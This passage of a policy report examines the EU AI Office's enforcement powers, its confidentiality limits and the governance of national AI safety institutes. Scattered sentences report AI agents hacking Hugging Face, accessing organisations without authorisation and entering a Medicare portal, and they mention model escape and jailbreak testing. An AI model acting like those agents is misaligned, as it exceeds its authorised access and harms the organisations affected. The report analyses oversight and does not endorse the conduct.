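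Each member state also has one representative on the AI Board, which advises and assists the Commission, according to *Governance* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. The Office's staff attend the Board's meetings without a vote, according to SpringLex's *Article 65 Establishment and structure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board*. The Office therefore only partly answers to the 27 states. They can advise it and, with Parliament, limit its budget, but none of them can order or stop a test.

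The Court of Justice of the EU can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A developer that considers an order for access excessive can therefore challenge it in court. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable remedy in September, when the White House merely asked them to withhold models from British testers.

### From a request for information to a fine

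The Office usually starts with informal talks. Since 2025, its staff have held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice". The Commission can use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient.

The European Commission's first formal step is a request for information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. The Commission can require developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to supply the documents the Act requires from them and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

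If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks, without having to show that the developer's answers fell short. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm, such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

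The Commission can then issue a decision that specifies what access it wants and by when. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, allows it to ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Testers may also inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model. They can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logs of the testers' activity. An institute that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation has to negotiate for each of these.

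The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly or choose others through an open call, from a standing list or under the EU's procurement rules. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must protect the secrets they see, and the developer can object in writing if it thinks an expert isn't independent.

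Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has found an apparent breach of the Act.

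The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. His lower ceiling of 1% for developers that withhold information or access appears to be a mistake, because Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* lists refusal of access among the breaches that carry the full fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

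These powers are less certain for a model that nobody in Europe can buy. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the Commission's power to keep a model off the market also suggests that it can act before release. But the Act's duties fall on "providers", a term it defines partly by whether a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. A company that used a model only internally, or released it only to American organisations as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, could argue that the Office had no right to see it. This gap in the Office's access could become serious, since the directors of UK AISI warned in November that companies increasingly keep their strongest models for internal use.

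### The first requests

The Office first used its formal powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU.

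One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other copyright and training data. Virkkunen said in October that the first went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, the German news agency dpa reports in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). No other member of the network has publicly demanded safety information from American and Chinese developers at the same time under threat of a fine.

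The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a "simple" request when the Office is supervising AI systems, meaning products built on models. Article 91 does require an answer when the request concerns the models themselves, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding.

The security questions covered external evaluation, protection of the models and monitoring of their use. According to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), they followed two incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model accessed three organisations without authorisation. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, and an institute without legal powers could only have asked again.

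Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The question may reach the Court of Justice if the Commission tries to fine someone over them.

There is no public record so far of an Article 92 evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine. This doesn't yet show that the Commission is timid. Christoph notes that it opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. But Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years", and most of that period will be over by February 2027.

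The Commission also has to consider the US government's reaction. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU, so Virkkunen's colleagues could have trade reasons, unrelated to the model, to delay a case. Nobody has reported such a delay at the AI Office.

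### Staff and outside testers

A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. About ten companies received the security questions, so the safety team had fewer than four people per company, and these companies may release several models a year. The 38 proposed posts would help considerably, but not before 2027.

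The Office's workload has also grown. Since 27 July it has had sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Christoph cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

The Office will therefore need outside evaluators for any large investigation. Christoph says few people are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and the rules on independence may reduce the number further, since many evaluators learned their trade by working for developers. The 12-month check still allows the Commission to hire someone with a recent contract if it judges the risk acceptable. The Commission may have to rely on academics with less experience of unreleased models if it is strict, but leniency will give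 a developer facing a fine an obvious line of defence.

The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise. These would allow its staff to test models without relying entirely on developers' assurances. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the environments, which suggests that developers' goodwill remains useful even to a body that can compel access. A developer's engineers know how to get the best performance out of their model, and a legal order can't easily make them share that knowledge willingly.

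### What the Office can share with other institutes

The Office has not needed any legal powers for its work in the network so far. It commented on the cybersecurity tests of February 2025 and helped run those of July 2025. Both rounds tested models that anyone could download, and the Office could share the results freely.

Information that the Commission obtains under the Act is subject to the confidentiality rules in Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, which cover trade secrets, source code, national security interests and the effectiveness of investigations. Protecting investigations may give the Office a reason not to disclose a test even when the results contain no trade secret. Officials must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Testers in the network's 2024 pilot explained their different scores by exchanging transcripts, but the Office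 may have deleted its transcripts by the time a foreign institute gets a different score.

Under Article 78(5), the Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in countries outside the EU if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. Eight of the network's other nine members are outside the EU. The American, British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes have no regulatory powers, so on a literal reading the Commission couldn't send them a developer's confidential information even with such an arrangement, and the network's Mission Statement doesn't provide one. A court might read "regulatory authorities" more broadly, but an official deciding whether to send a test log to the British institute has good reason to be cautious.

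The Office could presumably still share its information if the developer agreed. Article 78(4) also preserves the authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings across borders. Those rights might cover a general warning that a model can escape its test environment, but it is unclear whether they would allow the Office to send the details to a foreign institute.

The possible use of test results as evidence also creates a problem for institutes that lend tests to the Office. Suppose UK AISI lends the Office a private set of hacking tasks, and the Office uses them in an evaluation that leads to proceedings against a developer. Under the implementing regulation, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's whole file without redactions. Anyone who gave the Commission documents voluntarily is taken to have agreed to this. The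 experts may use what they see only for the case, but UK AISI could no longer be sure that its tasks were secret. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional circumstances, and its correspondence with "other competent authorities" is exempt, but an institute that isn't a regulator may not count as one.

Methods are much easier to share than findings. The Commission's August requests to companies came with guidance on how outside evaluators should test their models, according to Virkkunen. The network had completed its own guidance for such evaluators a month earlier. If the two sets of guidance agree, the Office could give about ten of the most important developers a practical reason to follow the network's voluntary advice. If they differ, a developer may have to run separate tests for the Commission and for everyone else. The Commission's guidance doesn't appear to be public, so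 outsiders can't compare the two.

Christoph hopes that EU enforcement will produce "portable compliance information" that regulators elsewhere can build on. Article 78 makes this harder than he implies, because the most useful information will often be confidential. The Office isn't allowed to share that information privately with the other members, but it could still help them by publishing how it tested a model and what it concluded, with the developer's secrets removed.

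### Whether the network could copy it

Supporters of stronger international testing could cite the Office as a working example of shared accountability. Twenty-seven countries have accepted one law and one enforcer for general-purpose models, and none can block a test alone. A French government that wanted to protect Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer, could object in the AI Board and lobby commissioners, but it couldn't order the Office to stop a test. Christoph also argues that central enforcement avoids a weakness of the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce with uneven resources and results.

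The Office works this way because of institutions that the network doesn't have. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, the Commission has its own budget, and the Court of Justice can settle disputes between the Commission, companies and governments. Member states built these institutions through decades of treaties, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States will not let a foreign court decide whether Kenya may test an American model, and most other members of the network would probably refuse a similar arrangement. A developer that defied the Commission could also lose its European customers, but it would lose nothing by ignoring a request from the network.

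I think the reply is right about compulsion, but the example has another weakness. The member states share the law, while the Commission runs the Office day to day. This protects the Office from any single national government but leaves it dependent on one political executive, much as UK AISI depends on British ministers. The Office is also no more accountable to Canada or Japan than the American institute is. It took part in joint tests because the Commission wanted it to, and the Commission could withdraw it without breaking the AI Act.

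Institutes could adopt some of the Office's procedures without a treaty, although these would not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. They could consult each other before a major test, give written reasons when they refuse to share a result, and apply common rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest. They could also let independent scientists issue warnings that the institute's superiors can't suppress.

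## Japan, South Korea and Singapore, where technical bodies host the institute

The Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes took a visible part in the joint exercises, although they have none of the AI Office's powers over developers and their countries have no developer to rival OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Japan's institute sits in a digital agency, South Korea's in a state research institute and Singapore's in a university centre, so at least one layer of management separates each from a minister. This separation may have kept politics out of their testing. In Japan it has also made the institute slow and short of staff, and the government is now trying to reduce the management between the institute and ministers.

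### Japan: twelve ministries and thirty people

Prime Minister Kishida ordered the creation of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in December 2023, and it opened two months later. Its secretariat is in the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA), which was called the Information-technology Promotion Agency in English until 2026, according to IPA. The agency answers to the economy ministry (METI) and, since April 2025, also to the Digital Agency, according to IPA's slides of May 2026. Kenji Hiramoto, a deputy director of J-AISI, said in a 2024 question-and-answer session that IPA was chosen partly because its security centre already collected information about AI. He told the same seminar that J-AISI gave technical support to government regulators but was not a regulator itself (Hiramoto, 2024, *AI 規制について*).

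J-AISI (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five technical bodies, including IPA, as participants, which make decisions in two committees. The Cabinet Office runs a council of senior officials that sets the government's policy on AI safety. A steering committee of more junior officials and representatives of the technical bodies, chaired by J-AISI's director, handles the institute's own work. Under its charter, J-AISI's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), the steering committee meets about once a month and a smaller executive group meets about once a week. If a question requires agreement between ministries, J-AISI's staff ask the Cabinet Office for help. An invitation to lead a joint test would therefore probably go to the executive group first, and reach the council only if it raised a question of government policy.

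Japan's institute gets its money and staff through IPA. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a spending plan, shows funds passing from the Cabinet Office to METI, then to IPA as a grant, and then to private contractors. IPA employs the specialists. Under its staff rules of March 2026, IPA's head sets the length of their contracts, up to five years, and its managers direct their work.

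The Japanese institute's organisation charts name its director, Akiko Murakami, but don't show who appointed her. She is also a senior executive at Sompo, an insurance group. A minister probably has less influence over her career than over a civil servant's, but a director with a second job in industry may face other conflicts of interest.

J-AISI complained about this structure in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose partners work under different rules on handling information. It says that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond "flexibly and promptly", and that limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit.

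Japan's Cabinet Office found in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan to strengthen the institute, that J-AISI could not build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models, and that it used the national research institutes' results without directing their work. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made a data set for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, which J-AISI gave to other countries under its own name. The electronics company NEC and other contractors built an automatic testing tool that J-AISI published. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of money and staff, and concluded that J-AISI had produced only guides for companies.

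J-AISI repeated the joint language tests of February 2025 in Japanese on its own system, but it borrowed outside expertise to do so. *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (Tsukiji et al., 2025), a conference talk on the joint exercises, had contributors from J-AISI, IPA, the National Institute of Informatics, the University of Tokyo and a private company.

J-AISI had 25 or 26 staff in July 2024 and 31 in April 2026, some of whom also had other jobs. Its funding has grown much faster. The Cabinet Office lists ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for the 2024 financial year and ¥8.8 billion from the one for 2025. The 2025 sum is about $59 million at the exchange rate in the same document, nearly six times the American institute's annual allocation. However, it is one-off funding, and part of it pays another institute for research on robot safety.

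### What Japan's AI law changed

J-AISI began with a prime minister's instruction, not a law. Japan's AI Act, fully in force since September 2025, left the institute inside IPA and gave the government new ways to direct it. The Act relies largely on voluntary action by companies, but it requires the government to adopt a Basic Plan for AI. In the first plan, from December 2025, the cabinet called for J-AISI to double its staff immediately and start evaluating models. J-AISI is also to provide technical help when the government uses Article 16 of the Act to investigate harmful uses of AI, such as deepfakes.

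The plan is followed up by an AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of all ministers and is chaired by the prime minister. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers there to aim for an institute staff of 200, on the British model, with people from every ministry, business and universities. The Cabinet Office's roadmap has lower figures of 60 people in the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028. The Cabinet Office also planned to borrow 13 officials from the ministries, including five to work on safety guidelines and certification and only one to work on relations with foreign institutes.

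Jiji Press reports that Japan's cabinet adopted a revised plan on 14 July 2026. In the draft, the Cabinet Office is the lead ministry for strengthening J-AISI and for Japan's work in the network, which it shares with the foreign, economy and communications ministries.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party wants to go further and make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of J-AISI, with regular funding from both that office and METI. This would require changing the law, which the Cabinet Office said in April it needed to consider. At the beginning of July, J-AISI still listed only METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors. The party and the Cabinet Office wanted the institute to have more money, more staff and a stronger department behind it, and neither gave political interference as a reason for the change.

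### South Korea: an article in the law

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body under the Ministry of Science and ICT. It started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper reported concerns that this was too few people for strong international cooperation. It is unclear how much the institute has grown since, what its budget is and who formally appoints its director.

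The South Korean institute's legal basis is clearer. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period (Chung, 2026, *APAA e-Newsletter*). Article 12, in the version published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), deals with the institute. The OECD describes it as a specialised body for protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. The British and American institutes have no comparable law.

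An institute with a legal basis may still lack money or broad powers. The think tank ITIF, in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), urged legislators to amend Article 12 so that the institute could test AI systems already in use and publish its findings. ITIF evidently thought the original text did not authorise this clearly enough.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page assigns "collaboration with AI safety institutes worldwide" to its policy section, which also deals with AI risks to national security. Korean scientists who take part in joint exercises are therefore carrying out one of the institute's standing tasks. The American institute's mandate has not listed such collaboration since 2025.

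### Singapore: a university centre and a government authority

Singapore designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute. According to the think-tank surveys of 2024, the authority above it is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital sector and comes under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The institute's scientists therefore work at a university, under a government authority that has its own foreign contacts.

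The two bodies appear to divide the international work. The institute's website has the full reports on the second and third joint exercises, and J-AISI's annual report links to them. IMDA's website presents the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, in which participants attack models to find their weaknesses. J-AISI attends the challenge regularly, and private Japanese security companies also attended in January 2026. J-AISI and the Singapore institute have also hosted a side event together.

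This arrangement may explain how a small country could lead all three exercises, since IMDA can bring in governments and companies and the university supplies researchers. But Singapore's budget for the institute, its staff size and how its head is appointed are harder to establish than its output, so it is hard to separate the effect of the structure from that of generous funding.

### Why countries without leading developers took part

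Officials in Japan and South Korea have said what they want from their institutes, though usually without mentioning joint tests. The motives given below for Singapore are inferences from its conduct.

Language is an obvious motive. The Cabinet Office intends to spend part of J-AISI's new money on methods for checking whether models' Japanese output is safe, and to offer these methods to companies. In the revised plan it also wants AI that reflects Japanese culture and customs. In the February 2025 exercise, protection against jailbreaking was weakest in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Language is probably why Japan helped to lead the exercise, though this is an inference. American and British testers have less reason to check a model's Japanese, and few of them could. Singapore has four official languages, so it too has a practical interest in models that are safe outside English.

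The Koreans have been the most open about trade. Kim Myung-joo, the first director, promised that his institute would not be a regulator and would not obstruct companies expanding overseas. At its opening he called it a "collaborative institution" that would help Korean companies reduce risks "that hinder their global competitiveness", according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Joint tests could help these companies compete if foreign buyers and regulators came to trust Korean results, but the network has no mutual recognition of results, so any benefit to exporters is still some way off.

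Japan has similar hopes for technical standards. The Cabinet Office proposes that one of J-AISI's missions be to use international standards to make Japan's AI sector more competitive. J-AISI also worked with a committee of experts on AI certification whose stated goal was "formulating a winning scenario for Japan". These goals are close to the American mandate's aim of dominating standards, and Japan has taken them as a reason to join in.

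A country that buys its most powerful models from abroad also has little say over how their developers test them. The Cabinet Office wants a stronger J-AISI so that Japan can lead international rule-making. J-AISI expects its open-source testing tool to help it present Japan's position "more concretely" to other institutes. The LDP hopes that foreign developers will one day ask J-AISI to evaluate their models before release. J-AISI took a small step in this direction in October 2025 with a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. The memorandum covers sharing information about evaluations and developing tests, but doesn't appear to include access to unreleased models.

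METI also had a more modest reason. Under its spending plan, J-AISI is to use the network's meetings to learn about security problems with AI agents, then write guides and build tools for Japanese companies. An institute with 30 people can learn a good deal this way from partners with larger laboratories. But METI's targets for the money cover guides, tools and data sets, not joint tests, so J-AISI could meet every target with very little testing abroad.

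These motives may also explain why the three institutes were most prominent in joint exercises on languages, where they could offer native speakers. Leading such an exercise doesn't show that an institute could test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities. J-AISI led one while it was, in the Cabinet Office's judgement, unable to evaluate models by itself.

### The three on the five channels

A dash in the table means that the official documents and think-tank surveys discussed here don't settle the point.

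| Channel | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | From the Cabinet Office through METI to IPA; ¥8.8 billion in the 2025 supplementary budget | — | — |
| Appointment of the head | Akiko Murakami is director, appointing authority unclear; IPA's head sets specialists' terms | Kim Myung-joo was first director, appointing authority unclear | — |
| Mandate | Council of ministries under the Cabinet Office, and the Basic Plan for AI | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Government designation of an existing centre |
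| Permission to share or publish | Publishes guides and reports; rules for sensitive results unclear | Published a further agent test with Singapore; rules unclear | Publishes the network's full test reports; rules unclear |
| Authority to commit the government abroad | Signed its own memorandum with Anthropic; Cabinet Office leads on the network | Collaboration is an official task; authority to make agreements unclear | — |

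The Japanese column shows that an institute can sit in a technical body without being politically independent. IPA manages the staff, but the Cabinet Office and METI control the money and the main policy decisions. J-AISI signed its memorandum with Anthropic, for example, on the day Takaichi received the company's chief executive, with Murakami and the minister for AI strategy present.

Governments still make the agreements between states. The Cabinet Office notes that the United States has memoranda with Japan and South Korea on subjects including industry standards. Institutes can carry out such agreements, but a university centre or research agency can't normally sign one for its country.

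### Distance or stable policy

All three institutes took part in both exercises of 2025, but only Singapore's role stayed the same. South Korea moved from translating and grading to running tests, while Japan moved from helping to lead the language strand to translating and grading. Japan's prime minister and the institute's host had not changed, but its reporting line had changed slightly in April, when the Digital Agency became IPA's second supervisor. The new supervisor may have contributed to Japan's smaller role, but so may a staff shortage or an agreement to take turns.

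South Korea is the most useful case because its government changed hands between the two exercises. The Constitutional Court removed President Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, won the election in June. The institute stayed at ETRI and did more in the July exercise than it had in February. The American institute also stayed in its technical agency when the presidency changed, but it stopped contributing. Since both hosts were technical bodies, distance from the minister cannot explain the difference.

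Government policy can change an institute's work. Trump's commerce secretary rewrote the American institute's mandate, while Lee's government in South Korea brought into force an AI law that the National Assembly had passed before he took office. But the Korean case is weak evidence of continuity, because Lee had been president for only about six weeks when the members published their July results. The Korean institute had probably done most of its work on them under the caretaker government, and a new leadership with different priorities would have had little time to intervene.

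Japan and Singapore are less informative. Japan has had three prime ministers since it founded J-AISI, all from the LDP, and the same party has governed Singapore since independence. Their institutes have not yet faced a government that wanted less international testing. If such a government came to power in Japan, IPA could do little to resist, because the money for joint work comes through two ministries.

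Japan's many ministries might still help protect J-AISI's place in the network. A minister who disliked the network would have to persuade the others or get the prime minister's support, whereas Lutnick needed only Trump's. Having so many ministries involved also makes it hard to decide on anything new. During the Cabinet Office's consultations on J-AISI, one participant worried that there was no forum for discussing Japan's position in international cooperation. Japan's steady attendance may therefore owe something to habit. J-AISI attended network meetings in San Diego in December 2025 and in India in February 2026. At the India meeting, the members released a paper on points of agreement and open questions in evaluation.

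The effect of moving J-AISI closer to the Cabinet Office, as proposed, would be hard to isolate, because the government is also trying to triple the institute's staff and has already given it more than twenty times as much supplementary funding as the year before. If Japan runs more tests in the next joint exercise, the extra people and computers will be at least as good an explanation as the new supervisor.

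## Canada, France, Australia and Kenya, where the institute is small or shared

The main alternative to the reporting line as an explanation for what an institute contributes is its money and staff. Canada, France, Australia and Kenya help to separate the two explanations, because none of their governments is known to have turned against joint testing. Canada and Australia are the best comparison. Both put the institute inside an industry ministry on a modest budget, yet Australia ran models in the 2025 joint exercises and Canada did not.

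### Canada: a ministry office with research partners

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the federal innovation ministry. It has been under Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, since 2025. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament, a small central office in the ministry handles policy and foreign contacts, and two partners organise most of the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) gives scientists grants for their own projects. The National Research Council, which runs the government's laboratories, works on projects that the government chooses.

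By the end of 2025 CIFAR had funded ten short projects and two longer ones, one on fake content in the courts and one on AI models' bias against dialects. The Canadian AI Safety Institute had started 13 more with the Research Council, including some on benchmarks and evaluations. The institute counts joint testing with other countries among its government-directed projects, so officials decide how much of it to do. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported at the institute's launch that the government had not yet decided which risks to test for, or whether to test models before their release.

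The institute's executive director, Alexandra Dostal, is also the ministry's senior assistant deputy minister for strategic policy. If the institute's findings ever conflicted with the ministry's policy, she would be responsible for both, and the public would probably not hear about the conflict.

The 2024 budget gave the institute C$50 million over five years. In June 2026 the government promised to expand the institute so that it could "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models" (the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026)). The promise probably came with little new money. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports an investment of C$50 million, but the consultancy Counsel Public Affairs traces that sum to the 2024 budget. In December 2026 Solomon added C$2 million for research on cyber defence, days after the government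 disclosed an attack on its own systems (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

Canada has done more for the network than its part in the tests suggests. In July 2025 it hosted the Vancouver meeting, where members settled the network's priorities and governance. Canada and Australia lead the network's research on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), and Canada published a research agenda on the subject, also in July 2025.

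The institute is probably missing from the list of members that ran models because of how the government set it up. Much of the money goes to outside scientists who choose their own subjects, and the institute was only three months old when the members published the second exercise. Nobody has reported that a minister told it to stay out.

### Australia: tests before there was an institute

Australia helped found the network a year before it had an institute. By the time the government announced one on 25 November 2025, Australians had already run models in two joint exercises. Scientists elsewhere in government, or close to it, presumably did that work.

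Australia's new institute is a branch of the industry ministry. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial papers released under freedom of information law, places it in the technology and digital policy division and states that it has no statutory powers. It has four teams: one evaluates models, one tracks new risks, one deals with Australian regulators, and one advises government agencies and manages relations with foreign experts and the intelligence services. The first of the institute's three functions includes collaborating with the network.

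The Australian institute's first head is Kate Conroy, who led the air force's work on AI. She is a branch head. Above her are the head of the division, a deputy secretary and the department's secretary, and then the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, the independent senator David Pocock asked why the government had not announced her appointment publicly, and why the institute had so little money. Ayres replied that the investment was substantial and that the institute would grow stronger over time. He also defended keeping it inside the department, as Britain and Canada had done with theirs.

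The institute has A$29.8 million over four years, of which only A$3.5 million was for the first year, and A$7.9 million a year after that. The department expected to start testing advanced models in-house by 30 April 2026, but on 25 May it still described the institute as "currently being established". By July the safety institute was working with the Gradient Institute, a research non-profit, to study the risks of AI agents interacting with each other (Weatherall 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). The safety institute was also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on their users' goals and values.

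Its position may soon change again. After an AI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, the government proposed an AI safety regulator, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. If the institute's scientists supply the regulator with evidence, developers may become more guarded with them, as CFG feared they would be with the European AI Office.

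### France: existing agencies under a shared name

France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) is more a coordinating arrangement than an organisation. The government announced it on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and chose not to create a new legal entity. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the metrology laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms.

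Two parts of government steer the French institute: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise in the economy ministry. They could easily want different things. A security official may prefer to keep a finding about cyber-attacks secret, while an official who promotes French companies may want to publish a favourable result.

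INESIA has no legal personality, so it normally can't employ people or sign contracts in its own name. It can put its name to a shared method or a joint report, since neither is legally binding. But if another member wanted French staff, computers or confidential data, one of the agencies would have to provide them under its own rules and with its superiors' consent. For the same reason, it is hard to tell what budget and staff, if any, INESIA has of its own.

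France has taken part in joint work despite this arrangement. It provided Britain with a cyber benchmark for one exercise and ran tests in the next. The members published the first of these less than two weeks after the government announced INESIA, so an existing agency must have built the benchmark. A shared institute can evidently contribute a good deal as long as one of its agencies already has something useful and is willing to share it. A promise to test a model every six months would be harder to keep, because the agencies have other work and INESIA does not employ their testers.

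### Kenya and the case for an African institute

Kenya is the network's only African member. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented the country at the launch, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). An envoy can probably speak for his government more easily than a laboratory head can, but has no laboratory to run tests. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa in 2025, and it is unclear whether Kenya has set one up since.

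Kenyans wrote and graded test tasks for the network but did not run the models. A likely reason is a shortage of computing power. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of advanced models.

Segun and colleagues propose a single institute for Africa. It would test models developed there, study risks in the region and advise governments on how to reduce them. It would also seek access to powerful computers so that it could evaluate the most advanced foreign models, and would represent African priorities abroad. They also want benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, which would help the network, whose automated graders did badly in Kiswahili.

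Part of the argument for sharing an institute is that most countries do little alone. Of 41 African countries in an international index of responsible AI, only 11 showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Kenya was the only one with a government framework, government action and activity by organisations outside government. The index's data end in November 2023, so the number of active countries may have risen since.

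The proposal is less developed on who would be in charge. Segun and colleagues want the African Union's Commission to lead an annual forum on AI safety, but they don't say which body the institute would report to. They hope that companies and non-profits will help pay for their plans, which could make the institute answerable to those funders as well. A foreign company that provided the computers could also withdraw them, and Segun and colleagues themselves warn against dependence on foreign technology.

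An African institute might also want to work on different problems. Segun and colleagues list lost jobs, electronic waste and election manipulation among the risks of AI, while the network has concentrated on measurement methods. It is also unclear whether the institute would join the network as its own member, as the European Commission's office did, or lend its scientists to Kenya.

### Money, staff or ministers

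A dash in the table means the sources discussed here do not settle the point. The last column refers to the two joint exercises published in 2025.

| Member | Body in the network | Above it | Money | Staff | Ran models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | — | No |
| France | INESIA | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | — | — | Yes |
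| Australia | AI Safety Institute, since November 2025 | Industry ministry | A$29.8 million over four years | — | Yes |
| Kenya | Special envoy for technology | — | — | — | No |

Money does not seem to have decided who ran the tests. Canada had an institute and a budget of C$10 million a year, but it did no more than Australia, which had neither. Singapore is a stronger example because it led all three exercises with an institute budget that Weatherall puts at about A$11 million a year, close to Canada's. That is a single figure from a newspaper-style article, but if it is roughly right, generous funding does not explain Singapore's record.

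The type of ministry doesn't explain the difference between Canada and Australia either. What a country's testers were free to do in those months may matter more than both. The exercises used models and tests that a handful of engineers could run with a little computing power, and a government could find such engineers without an institute. Canada surely had them at its universities and the Research Council. For Kenya, a lack of computing power remains the most plausible explanation.

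Capacity will probably matter more as the tests get harder. Testing an unreleased model for its ability to attack computer networks takes specialists and secure computers, and companies are more likely to give a model to an institute that has both. Britain's institute gets about A$120 million a year, according to Dudley-Nicholson, or about 16 times Australia's yearly average. Changing Conroy's place in the hierarchy would not close that gap. But ministers also set the budget, so an institute may be small because of their priorities and not just because money is short.

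### Whether partnerships between two governments help the network

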